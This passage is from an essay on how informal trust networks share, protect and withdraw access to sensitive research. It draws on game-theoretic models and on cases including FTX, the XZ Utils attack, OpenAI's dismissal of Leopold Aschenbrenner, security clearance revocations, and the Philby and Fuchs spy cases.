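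The same reasoning applies to secrets. Imagine an author who has 20 equally valuable secrets to share with a colleague, one at a time. She gains as much when he keeps one as she loses when he betrays one, so she will share only if she thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that he will keep it. She believes there is only a 10 percent chance that he is sincerely honest. It may seem that she should tell him nothing, but an opportunist can see that betraying the first secret would cost him the other 19, so he keeps it. With n secrets left, including the current one, he is certain to keep it as long as

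p ≥ bⁿ⁻¹,

where p is the 10 percent chance that he is honest and b is the 50 percent she requires. Since 0.5⁴ is about 0.06 and 0.5³ is about 0.13, he keeps the first 16 secrets and begins to gamble on betrayal with the 17th.

The author has benefited from her colleague keeping 16 secrets, even though he was probably an opportunist. That may be all she needs if a secret has to last only until somebody fixes a problem. But an honest colleague and an opportunist would both have kept all 16, so she should still put the chance that he is honest at 10 percent.

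The earlier estimate that someone would need to keep about 300 secrets to prove a low leak rate understates the problem. It assumed that people are equally likely to leak each time, which fits careless people but not opportunists. Secrets also differ in value, so an author who tests a newcomer with small secrets before trusting him with a large one will catch gossips, but a patient opportunist will keep the small secrets because he is waiting for the large one.

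### Traders, false names and friends

Betrayers lose more when people they didn't harm also punish them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif described such an arrangement among the Maghribi traders, 11th-century Jewish merchants who sent goods around the Mediterranean to agents they couldn't supervise. According to Greif, they hired one another as agents, reported cheating in their letters, and collectively refused to employ anyone who had cheated. Around 1055 a trader accused of embezzlement in Jerusalem complained that merchants as far away as Sicily had stopped dealing with him.

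Suppose a member gets a yearly benefit of 0.1 from each of ten colleagues. If only the colleague he betrayed drops him, he loses 0.9 in future benefits. If all ten do, he loses 9. Historians disagree about how much the Maghribi traders relied on such collective boycotts. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the surviving letters contain little evidence of them and that the merchants also used courts, but Greif rejected their reading. Leaked ideas are harder to trace than a merchant's missing money, so colleagues may not notice a betrayal and punish it.

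Punishment also fails if members can cheat and then come back under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyses this problem in online communities. When new names are easy to get, the community's best defence is to distrust every newcomer until they have built up a record, which is hard on the honest ones. If it takes two years to regain full membership under a new name, an expelled member loses only 0.9 + 0.81, or about 1.7, instead of 9. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted intermediary could give each person one name that they can't replace, without revealing whose it is.

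People who know each other personally have less trouble with false names, but their trust can be exploited. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985) that personal relationships do more to keep people honest than contracts or general morality, but also create an opening for fraud, because the more completely somebody trusts a friend, the more that friend can take. He added that large frauds usually need a team whose members trust one another, so loyalty within a group can help its members deceive everyone else.

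### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried had better references than almost anyone who might ask to join a trust network. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes how, as a student in 2013, he met Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and one wealthy supporter of the movement lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million. TIME's sources said that without such donors, raising that much would have taken months and the terms would have been worse.

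In April 2018, four executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In their notes for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused, and they left with about half of the 30 employees. Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill and two other leading effective altruists, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and according to an email that TIME saw, he dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

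Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and became a billionaire. In 2022, while Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce the two men. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That November FTX collapsed with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

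The warnings never became common knowledge, partly because leaders also weighed the reputations of the people who gave them. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay after disputes at the Centre, and a quarrel between co-founders looked like one person's word against another's. Other people kept quiet. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing among effective altruists discouraged anyone who hoped to work in the movement from criticising him. Another said Bankman-Fried had boasted that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over her or anyone else who complained.

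TIME's sources may not have been typical. Another employee who quit in 2018 gave a milder account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad manager, but said Bankman-Fried had let him advise applicants not to join and had not asked him to sign anything that stopped him from criticising the firm. He also said Bankman-Fried had paid him for shares he had no written claim to. But he thought he could have predicted FTX's bad accounting from Alameda's.

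MacAskill gave his explanation in *Personal reflections on FTX*, about a year and a half after the collapse. He remembered hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a poor manager, and that Alameda was going to fail. But Alameda and FTX succeeded enormously, and leading investment firms put money into FTX. Former critics began trading on FTX, and some advised Bankman-Fried's charitable fund or accepted its grants. One of those who had left with the most animosity told MacAskill after the collapse that they had been as surprised as anyone.

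The critics had made two claims, that the firm would fail and that its founder was dishonest. The firm's success disproved the first, and people dropped the second too, although a dishonest founder can make a lot of money. One former employee wrote that saying anything more negative in 2022 would have felt like refusing to learn from having been wrong. A network can make the same mistake if it records only a general verdict on someone, so it would do better to record what each person saw them do.

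Money made it easier to drop the doubts about Bankman-Fried. His fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. A commenter under MacAskill's post argued that the critics' later dealings with FTX proved nothing, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to the money. In the model, a traitor is supposed to lose his membership, but here the people who would have had to expel Bankman-Fried stood to lose more than he did.

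Another commenter described how several people had each held a piece of the evidence. He knew about reckless spending and risky business practices, and in November 2021 he estimated a 10 percent chance per year that customers would lose money, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. He told one person everything he knew, and that person later forgot most of it. When he tried to arrange more conversations, people were busy or worried about the risks of sharing sensitive information. Trust networks look for discretion in their members, but it also keeps members from sharing what they know about one another.

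Even perfect communication would probably not have revealed the fraud. None of the people who gave warnings foresaw it, and prosecutors dated its start to 2019, after the dispute at Alameda. According to *EV updates*, the law firm Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, had known of the fraud. But a credible report that someone lies to his investors is reason enough to stop vouching for him, even if no one knows of a crime.

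MacAskill says that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also took part in the fraud. He had heard doubts about Bankman-Fried but not about them, and everyone described one of the three as kind, thoughtful and honest. This fits Granovetter's point that fraud works best in teams whose members trust each other. It also shows that even an accurate reputation is a limited guide, because people who have always behaved well can join a fraud led by somebody they trust.

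Reputation also does less to deter someone who expects to lose it anyway. In June 2022, when lenders demanded repayment from Alameda, it paid them with FTX customers' money. Suppose Bankman-Fried had thought he had an 80 percent chance of being ruined if he didn't use that money. In the model, his reputation would then have been worth only 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, to him, and a successful fraud might have saved it. Nobody knows what odds he had in mind. But a member of a trust network whose company is failing, or who expects to be dismissed, may reason the same way, and other members can't tell from his past honesty that his position has changed.

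### XZ Utils

Unlike Bankman-Fried, the attacker who targeted XZ Utils was known only by a name. XZ Utils is free compression software included on many Linux computers, and Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, suggest that having a single developer and only about ten active members in its chat channel made the project attractive to an attacker.

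The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the social side of the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, and useful ones followed. In April 2022 a user called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. Another, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone was still looking after a related project. Collin apologised, explained that he had long-term mental health problems, and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar told others to wait for a new maintainer. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health but the community wanted more.

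Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that somebody created such accounts to bully Collin and then abandoned them. If so, one attacker or team played both the helpful newcomer and the people who demanded his promotion. An author who counts recommendations without checking where they come from could be fooled in the same way.

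At the end of June 2022, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. By December, Jia Tan could change the software directly, and in March 2023 he published a new version himself. In February 2024 he hid malicious code among the test files and released a version that would have let anyone with the right key secretly run commands on certain computers without logging in.

Jia Tan's good reputation was largely deserved. He made more than 500 contributions across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of his significant contributions to XZ Utils are still in the code. A careful reviewer who checked his early work would have found it sound and trusted him more.

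This is close to the behaviour Kreps and Wilson described, in which an attacker behaves well until late. He took about 14 months to gain the power to change the software directly, and about another 14 to use it. When he was exposed, he lost only the name, because nobody has publicly proved who he was. If he spent half his working time on the project and that time was worth $200,000 a year, the reputation cost about $230,000. Criminals or a government might consider that cheap for secret access to a very large number of computers.

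Trust in Jia Tan had also begun to spread. Eight days before the discovery, Collin proposed listing him as a maintainer of the related code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm. Collin was vouching for a colleague who had helped him for more than two years.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, uncovered the attack in March 2024 while investigating why logins were using too much processing power. Most users had not yet installed the malicious code. Przymus and Durieux attribute his discovery partly to luck. Nobody found out by studying Jia Tan's character or record. Anyone can test what a program does, as Freund did, but a confidant who leaks a research idea leaves nothing to measure.

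### Looking for impostors

Since the attack, some researchers have looked for ways to spot contributors like Jia Tan from records of who contributed what. *Beneath the Mask* points out that much of his manipulation took place in public project records, yet nobody had tried to automate a search for similar behaviour elsewhere. Przymus and Durieux found that he mainly wrote code in 2022, took over routine chores such as translations and the software's build system in 2023, and returned to code in early 2024. Each step looked helpful at the time, and an overworked maintainer would have welcomed it.

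Their study also shows how hard it is to judge a contributor even in hindsight. In 2023, a different account supplied a feature that the attack later relied on. The account's owner had the expertise the work required, made only a few contributions and then disappeared. Even with the complete record, Przymus and Durieux couldn't tell whether this person was part of the plot. Many honest volunteers also write a few good patches and then lose interest.

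Automatic detection also has the same base-rate problem as the polygraph. If one contributor in 100,000 were an impostor, a program that caught every impostor but also flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each impostor. Maintainers who already have too little time would soon ignore its warnings.

Checking names is more promising. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a meeting where US government software specialists stressed the importance of knowing who develops the software they use. Requiring a verified name would have made Jia Tan much harder to create. But an impostor can use someone else's name. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and the company caught him only when he began loading malicious software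 onto his work laptop. There is much less research on impostors among scientists. Scientists usually meet colleagues in person and have supervisors who remember them, but an AI researcher who works remotely and has only ever published online is easier to imitate.

### High trust, or trust that can be checked

FTX led effective altruists to argue about whether they had been too trusting. In *EA is a global community—but should it be?*, David Manheim distinguished trust that rests on goodwill from trust that rests on a real chance of getting caught. Where he was a graduate student, people could trust one another because cheating was difficult. He used to leave his wallet on his desk, sometimes for an hour. After a theft, an email warned that the culprit would face expulsion and that the institution could check its security cameras, which he hadn't known about. Somebody also reviewed the time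 sheets and questioned a student who had claimed two 16-hour days in one week, though she had really worked them.

Manheim thought effective altruists had trusted people by default, which works only in a small group. He had been too trusting himself. Most people won't steal a wallet, he wrote, but that doesn't mean they can run a large business with almost no oversight. To solve this, he thought the movement could either build institutions to check its members, perhaps by issuing credentials, or stop being a single global community. He leaned towards the second because he doubted the first could work without something like a church.

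One reader recommended making the community even more trusting. The reader argued that low-trust societies have more crime and corruption because people trust only their immediate circle and defend its members when they do wrong, and that a large community gives whistleblowers more people to tell. The reader proposed stating ethical rules more clearly and calling out, or even banishing, anyone who broke them. Manheim replied that this would centralise the community around trust without providing a way to build it. People who had doubts about Bankman-Fried had kept their doubts quiet because they feared censure from that community.

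The reader's proposal depends on checks more than it seems to, because a community can banish only the people it catches. In the model, raising the chance of discovery from 30 to 60 percent doubles an opportunist's expected loss from 2.7 to 5.4. Even if the checks annoy members so much that membership is worth only 0.9 a year, the expected loss is still about 4.9. But the reader was right that warmth matters, because checks often begin when a member trusts somebody enough to report a worry.

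Much of the argument is about what to check. A commenter on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* observed that nobody would be satisfied with a bank whose main protection against fraud was hoping that its executives heard rumours. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* suggested that MacAskill and the Centre may have lacked the expertise to interpret the warnings they received. The former employee who disputed parts of TIME's account wanted checks that happen whether or not anybody is suspicious. MacAskill similarly thought that pooling opinions about Bankman-Fried might have helped a little, but that it would have helped much more to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Anyone could have asked about those without judging his character.

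Effective Ventures adopted some checks of this kind. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, its American chief executive, Zach Robinson, explains that it now checks the background of everyone who gives more than a certain amount, and that it strengthened its whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules. When FTX collapsed, the organisation was responsible for about a dozen projects, and a few months earlier it had employed only one lawyer. The boards later decided to wind it down and make its projects independent, so the reforms had little time to be tested. Bankman-Fried might well have passed a background check in 2021, since no court had convicted him of anything.

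An author sharing research can ask a reader comparable questions, such as where he will keep the file, who else can open it, and whether his employer has a right to see it. She can also change a harmless detail in each copy, so that she can tell whose copy it was if someone posts the document. This makes her more likely to catch someone who passes on the file, but not someone who explains the idea to a rival in conversation. When an idea is worth far more to a rival than membership is to the reader, she is relying on his conscience, and a patient opportunist will already have convinced her that he is trustworthy.

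## How is a member's trust withdrawn?

### What expulsion can and can't do

An author who finds out that a colleague has leaked her work can stop confiding in him, warn others about him and try to punish him, perhaps by getting him dismissed, but she can't make him forget what he knows. If he has learned 20 secrets over ten years and would have learned two more in the coming year, expelling him protects only those two.

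Expulsion may even endanger the other 20. A selfish member keeps quiet to protect his place in the network, which was worth 9 in the repeated game. Once expelled, he has nothing left to lose there and would sell the secrets at any price. He may also be angry, and disgruntlement was a common motive among recent American spies.

A network can reduce this risk by demoting a member instead of expelling him, so that he stops hearing the most dangerous results but keeps his invitations and most of his friends. If demotion leaves him half the value of membership, he still has 4.5 to lose. An employer can pay a departing engineer to promise silence. An author can also assume that the secret is already out and repair the flaw sooner, or alert the people it could hurt. An access list helps by showing which secrets the member knew.

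Somebody also has to decide whether an accusation is true. The table compares the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Conjecture under its 2022 policy, and the US government when it withdraws a security clearance.

| | Community health team | Conjecture | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few staff members | The infohazard coordinator | The agency responsible for the clearance |
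| Main evidence | Complaints, often confidential | Whatever shows who told whom, and whether they meant to | An investigator's file, public records and alerts from continuous vetting |
| Who learns the reasons | Sometimes nobody outside the team | Everyone who already knew the secret | The accused, in writing |
| Appeal | A complaint to the team's manager or the head of the Centre | None in the policy, though outsiders may review the case | A written reply, a personal appearance and a review inside the government |

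### When the invitations stop

Most informal networks have no procedure for withdrawing trust. People stop sending a member drafts and inviting him to workshops, often without telling him, because an explanation would start a quarrel. He may not notice for months, and then he can't tell whether his friends distrust him or are just busy. Since nobody has accused him of anything, he can't defend himself against a mistaken suspicion. Even when the suspicion is justified, people in another city may not hear of it and may go on confiding in him.

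Effective altruists have given part of this work to paid staff. Julia Wise, who has handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism since 2016, wrote in *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (2022) that her team could do nothing about a complaint, talk to the person, bar them from the Centre's events, inform other organisations or, very rarely, warn the public. It can't expel anyone from effective altruism, which has no membership list. According to the Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team doesn't run conference admissions, but it sometimes asks the staff who do to turn away people who have caused problems.

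The team deals with harassment, threats and dishonesty, and none of the cases Wise summarised involved leaked research. Its record is still useful because few informal communities publish how they exclude people. Wise counted 19 cases in about a year, roughly 2021. In two, she barred someone from the Centre's conferences, one for deliberately endangering another person and sending threats, the other after several complaints. Most of the rest ended in conversations, advice to local organisers or no action.

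In one of those cases, a grantmaking organisation had heard a vague rumour of misconduct by somebody in its field. Wise traced the story to its source, found that the original complaint was less serious than the rumour suggested, and told the grantmakers what had happened. If nobody had done this, the person might have lost grants for years without knowing why.

Often, though, the accused can't defend himself. Wise describes "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner says he intimidated her during an argument, and people in a city where he used to live say he was pushy and pressured somebody into letting him stay with them. None of them wants Steve to know they complained. When he applies to a conference, Wise tells him he can't come because of several concerns, but she can't tell him what they are.

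Wise concedes that a court would never work this way and that Steve's answers might change her mind. She still keeps the complaints confidential, because people who regret speaking to her will warn others not to. If breaking one confidence exposes a culprit today but discourages five people from reporting later, the community may be less safe. This is a good argument for protecting someone who fears retaliation, but it applies less well to leaks, where the evidence may be a forwarded file that an investigator can show to the accused without exposing a witness.

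A central team can also connect complaints that separate groups would dismiss. Suppose a single complaint has a 30 percent chance of being unfounded. If three people complain independently, the chance that all three are unfounded is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. As with vouching, complaints that only repeat hearsay add nothing. One critic thought the team should disband so that nobody would rely on protection it might not provide.

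Rejected applicants may learn even less than Steve did. According to *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, the Centre for Effective Altruism receives thousands of applications and usually gives no specific reasons for refusing one, partly because many of the judgements are subjective. Applicants can send more information if they think the Centre has missed something, but it's hard for them to correct a mistake without knowing why they were refused.

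### When the judge is a friend of the accused

The team's procedures failed in a case involving a director of its parent organisation. He resigned in February 2023 after reports of sexual misconduct. In 2024 the boards of EV US and EV UK, the two charities that made up Effective Ventures, published their findings from a law firm's investigation. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, several of whom were upset by it. Some of this happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. He later said that the general impression given by the findings was broadly accurate.

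Wise was his friend, and no rule required her to hand the case to a colleague. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but thought it damaged the credibility of her investigation. Her manager knew only some of the facts. She told the full boards about the complaints only after *TIME* had described the man anonymously. Wise apologised, and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to get a second opinion.

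The boards barred him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years and required him to take training before he returned. After that, he would still need their permission to attend overnight events. These terms were clearer than silence because they set an end date and specified what he had to do. But the boards withheld much of the evidence to protect the women, and their decision bound only projects that remained part of Effective Ventures, which was breaking up. Each project would later have to decide for itself without seeing the full report.

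A dispute followed about how such a person regains trust. A colleague who had known the director for years wrote that the director had failed to understand other people's feelings but was not a predator, and many readers approved. Another member objected that a manipulator who behaved well towards men would have earned the same praise from this colleague. A good character reference shouldn't change anybody's opinion if a manipulator's friend is as likely to write it as a reformed man's friend. A third member thought the reference counted for something, since few people had written such comments about Bankman-Fried. The objector replied that the cases were not comparable, because Bankman-Fried's fraud was already beyond dispute when people commented.

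The team now has written rules on conflicts of interest, which cover close friends, partners, housemates and anyone who has given a staff member money. When a staff member has such a conflict, the team tries to pass the case to a colleague. If the complaint concerns somebody with power over the team, such as a major funder, the team discusses alternatives, including an outside opinion, with the Centre's leaders or lawyers. A small trust network would struggle to copy this, because everyone able to judge a member may be that member's friend.

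### Dismissal at Conjecture

Employers have a more definite punishment, dismissal. Conjecture's policy was to immediately fire anyone who intentionally broke the secrecy rules, including senior leaders. Staff also signed non-disclosure agreements that repeated the rules. Leahy, as coordinator, decided alone whether a leak was intentional, but he had to be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret, and they could lose confidence in him if he judged unfairly.

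If Leahy was accused, the next person in the line of succession would judge him. That was better than letting him judge himself, but finding the chief executive guilty might destroy the company that employed them both. The company could also bring in outsiders, but it didn't have to. Employees who didn't know the secret couldn't examine the reasoning in either case.

Conjecture also told staff to share secrets aloud and keep them out of writing when possible. This leaves less for a thief to copy, but also less evidence of who told whom, so a coordinator investigating a leak might have to rely mostly on people's memories.

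The policy treated mistakes more gently, and it promised not to dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the breach was particularly egregious. Leniency encourages people to confess promptly, when the company may still be able to limit the damage. Suppose an engineer accidentally reveals a secret and has a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing his job. If he thinks only of himself, he will confess only if he expects the penalty for confessing to be lighter than a 20 percent chance of dismissal.

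By default, the community health team doesn't use unflattering information against someone who volunteered it and is the only source. Exceptions include possible crimes and physical danger. In one of the Centre's invented examples, Ben admits that he lied on a grant application to another organisation. At first, the team only talks to him about it, but if a co-worker reports the same lie, it may keep him out of conferences. A trust network could offer similar protection to members who admit accidental leaks, but an opportunist might confess to a small leak to hide a larger one.

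### OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

He gave his account two months later in Patel's podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. In 2023 he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides didn't work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this a secret,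 because OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan for his team a couple of months before he wrote the document.

Aschenbrenner believed the real reason for his dismissal was a different document, a memo he had written calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that, without this earlier warning, he would only have been warned for the leak.

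OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation" (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). The company also disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and his departure (Goldman, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, 2025). By his account, OpenAI accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. He says he replied that he had spent one day on it more than six months earlier.

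Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared the document, but disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the reason he lost his job. Aschenbrenner said that colleagues sent safety ideas to outsiders all the time. If that is true, the sharing can't by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed him, since a company whose staff routinely break a secrecy rule can use it against whomever it wants to remove. If it isn't true, he misjudged what his employer considered sensitive, which is a reasonable ground for withdrawing trust.

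The interview that led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal also covered much more than the leak. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said a lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and government involvement, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who hadn't signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the board removed him in 2023. On this account, OpenAI was assessing his aims while accusing him of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he would have found it reasonable for the company to say openly that it no longer trusted him to support its direction.

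Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. Two months after his dismissal he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting rapid progress in AI, and started a hedge fund. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that he had taken ideas that were already common wisdom inside the leading companies and presented them well, which a person can do without stealing any documents. A dismissal works as a warning only to people who accept the employer's judgement, and Aschenbrenner's plainly didn't persuade investors to distrust him.

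### Losing a security clearance

A person whose clearance the government wants to revoke is entitled to more than Steve or Aschenbrenner received. Executive Order 12968 requires the agency to give him a written explanation, usually called a statement of reasons (ClearanceJobs, *Due process for denying or revoking security clearance*, 2020). He can reply in writing, ask for a review, and request the documents behind the decision, which the agency must supply within 30 days if he is entitled to them.

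A clearance holder can present his case in person to an administrative judge, a senior security official or a panel, depending on the agency. According to ClearanceJobs, most contractors' employees outside the intelligence agencies can also question the witnesses against them, with rare exceptions. Steve's accusers could stay anonymous because nobody had to prove anything against him. A formal process can still be unfair. A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs had seen statements of reasons so badly drafted that nobody could answer them properly.

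The reviewers all work for the executive branch, and the courts rarely intervene. Thomas Egan lost his labourer's job at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy denied him the clearance the job required, citing his criminal record and the drinking problems he had admitted. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the Board couldn't review the substance of the Navy's decision, only narrower points such as whether the Navy had denied the clearance and whether moving him to another job was feasible.

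An appeals court had presumed that employees can appeal against a dismissal unless Congress rules it out. Justice Harry Blackmun answered that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*). He argued that a clearance decision is a prediction about how somebody will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it. His argument is less convincing because nobody has measured how accurate the agencies' predictions are.

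Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, notes that officials often cite *Egan* as support for sweeping presidential power over secrets, although the case began as a question about what Congress meant in a statute. Lower courts have followed *Egan* even when people claimed that the procedure for revoking their clearances violated their constitutional rights. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a woman argued that the government had revoked her clearance without due process. The district court dismissed her case for lack of jurisdiction, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

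FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes recurring confusion over whether judges can hear claims of discrimination or retaliation. A Senate bill would require every agency to publish an appeal process and give a detailed written explanation. That would put the right to an explanation into a statute, which, unlike an executive order, a president can't cancel alone.

### Oppenheimer and the 2025 orders

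J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission questioned his past ties to Communists and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. There was some real evidence against him, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The three-member board that heard the case concluded that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners then voted four to one against him.

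Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired the next day anyway, and he already knew how to build the bomb. The decision therefore protected almost nothing, but it ended his influence on government policy. The hearing was also unfair. His lawyers couldn't see some of the documents used against him, while the FBI listened to his conversations with them and passed reports to the Commission. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

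In 2025 President Trump withdrew security clearances by direct order, without the usual individual reviews. On his first day in office he revoked those of dozens of former intelligence officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In March he also revoked the clearances of Biden, Kamala Harris and others, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

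In April, Trump revoked any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election while he was head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Trump ordered agencies to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned from the company within days.

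Krebs's colleagues hadn't been accused of anything. A network may have reason to question a leaker's close colleagues, who might have heard the secret from him. But suspending people because of whom they work with makes employers wary of hiring anyone who has offended the person in charge. That pressure can make people abandon a friend even if they don't believe the charge.

Zaid sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to stop applying the March order to him. The government could still revoke his clearance through the ordinary procedure for unrelated reasons. *Egan* therefore didn't prevent a court from intervening when the government had skipped that procedure.

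### Silent exclusion or public accusation

Silence is tempting because it costs the accuser little and does a wrongly accused person less damage than a public post would. Suppose that quietly excluding a suspect is worth 4 if he is guilty and does 1 unit of harm if he is innocent. If t is the chance that he is guilty, exclusion does more good than harm when

4t > 1 − t,

or when t is above 20 percent. Naming him in public warns more people, so suppose it is worth 6 if he is guilty but does 14 units of harm if he isn't. It then improves on quiet exclusion only when

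6t − 14(1 − t) > 4t − (1 − t),

which means when t is above about 87 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why Wise restricts people privately on evidence that would never justify a public warning.

Withdrawing trust without telling the member is dangerous. If a network excludes anyone it thinks has at least a 20 percent chance of being untrustworthy, it will be wrong about four in five of those who only just reach that threshold. If they aren't told, they can't point out the mistakes, and the network never learns how many it has made. Someone who dislikes a rival can get him excluded with a few private remarks. Secrecy can also help people who were rightly excluded, since people outside the network keep trusting them.

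A public accusation lets the accused reply and witnesses come forward, but a false one may do permanent damage. Accusations of leaking are also hard to prove in public, because the evidence may reveal more of the secret. People then hear that someone leaked, but not the details they would need to judge the claim. OpenAI told staff that Aschenbrenner had leaked, and he said that he and others had to press the company to say what.

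After most leaks, an author can show the suspect the evidence, let him answer, and ask someone who is friendly with neither of them to judge. If his answer doesn't satisfy them, she can tell the people who currently share secrets with him exactly what happened, such as that he forwarded a draft in May after promising not to, so they can decide whether it matters for their own work. A public warning makes sense when he is likely to move on to people she can't reach and the evidence is strong enough to publish. She should also set a date to reconsider, because without one a quiet exclusion tends to continue even after people have forgotten the reason for it.

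## Could formal vetting replace informal trust?

One argument for replacing informal trust with formal vetting altogether is that people who lose a security clearance usually get written reasons and a review, while people whose friends stop confiding in them often get neither. Britain adopted something close to full replacement for its most secret work in the early 1950s, after friends' recommendations had helped Soviet spies into its intelligence service and its atomic bomb project.

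### Philby, Fuchs and positive vetting

Kim Philby had been a Soviet agent for about six years when he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940. MI5, the domestic security service, found nothing against him in its records. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer who had known Philby's father in India, vouched for him. Vivian once asked the father over lunch about his son's Communist views at Cambridge, and the father dismissed them as schoolboy nonsense. By the end of the war, Philby was running the MI6 section that worked against the Soviet Union.

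Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a Communist, also joined the British bomb project on a recommendation. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited him and took him in as a lodger. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5 had concerns about Fuchs, but he was cleared after Peierls vouched for him. In peacetime, officials would have refused many scientists with Communist sympathies, but winning the war came first. When Fuchs moved to the United States in 1943, the Americans accepted Britain's assurances about its own scientists, so they were relying on MI5, which had relied partly on Peierls. Fuchs went on to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

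After the war Fuchs worked at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Its security officer, Henry Arnold, told MI5 in late 1946 that he was worried about Fuchs. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months and saw nothing suspicious, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. MI5 identified him as a spy only in 1949, after decoded Soviet messages pointed to a member of the British team in America. He pleaded guilty in March 1950.

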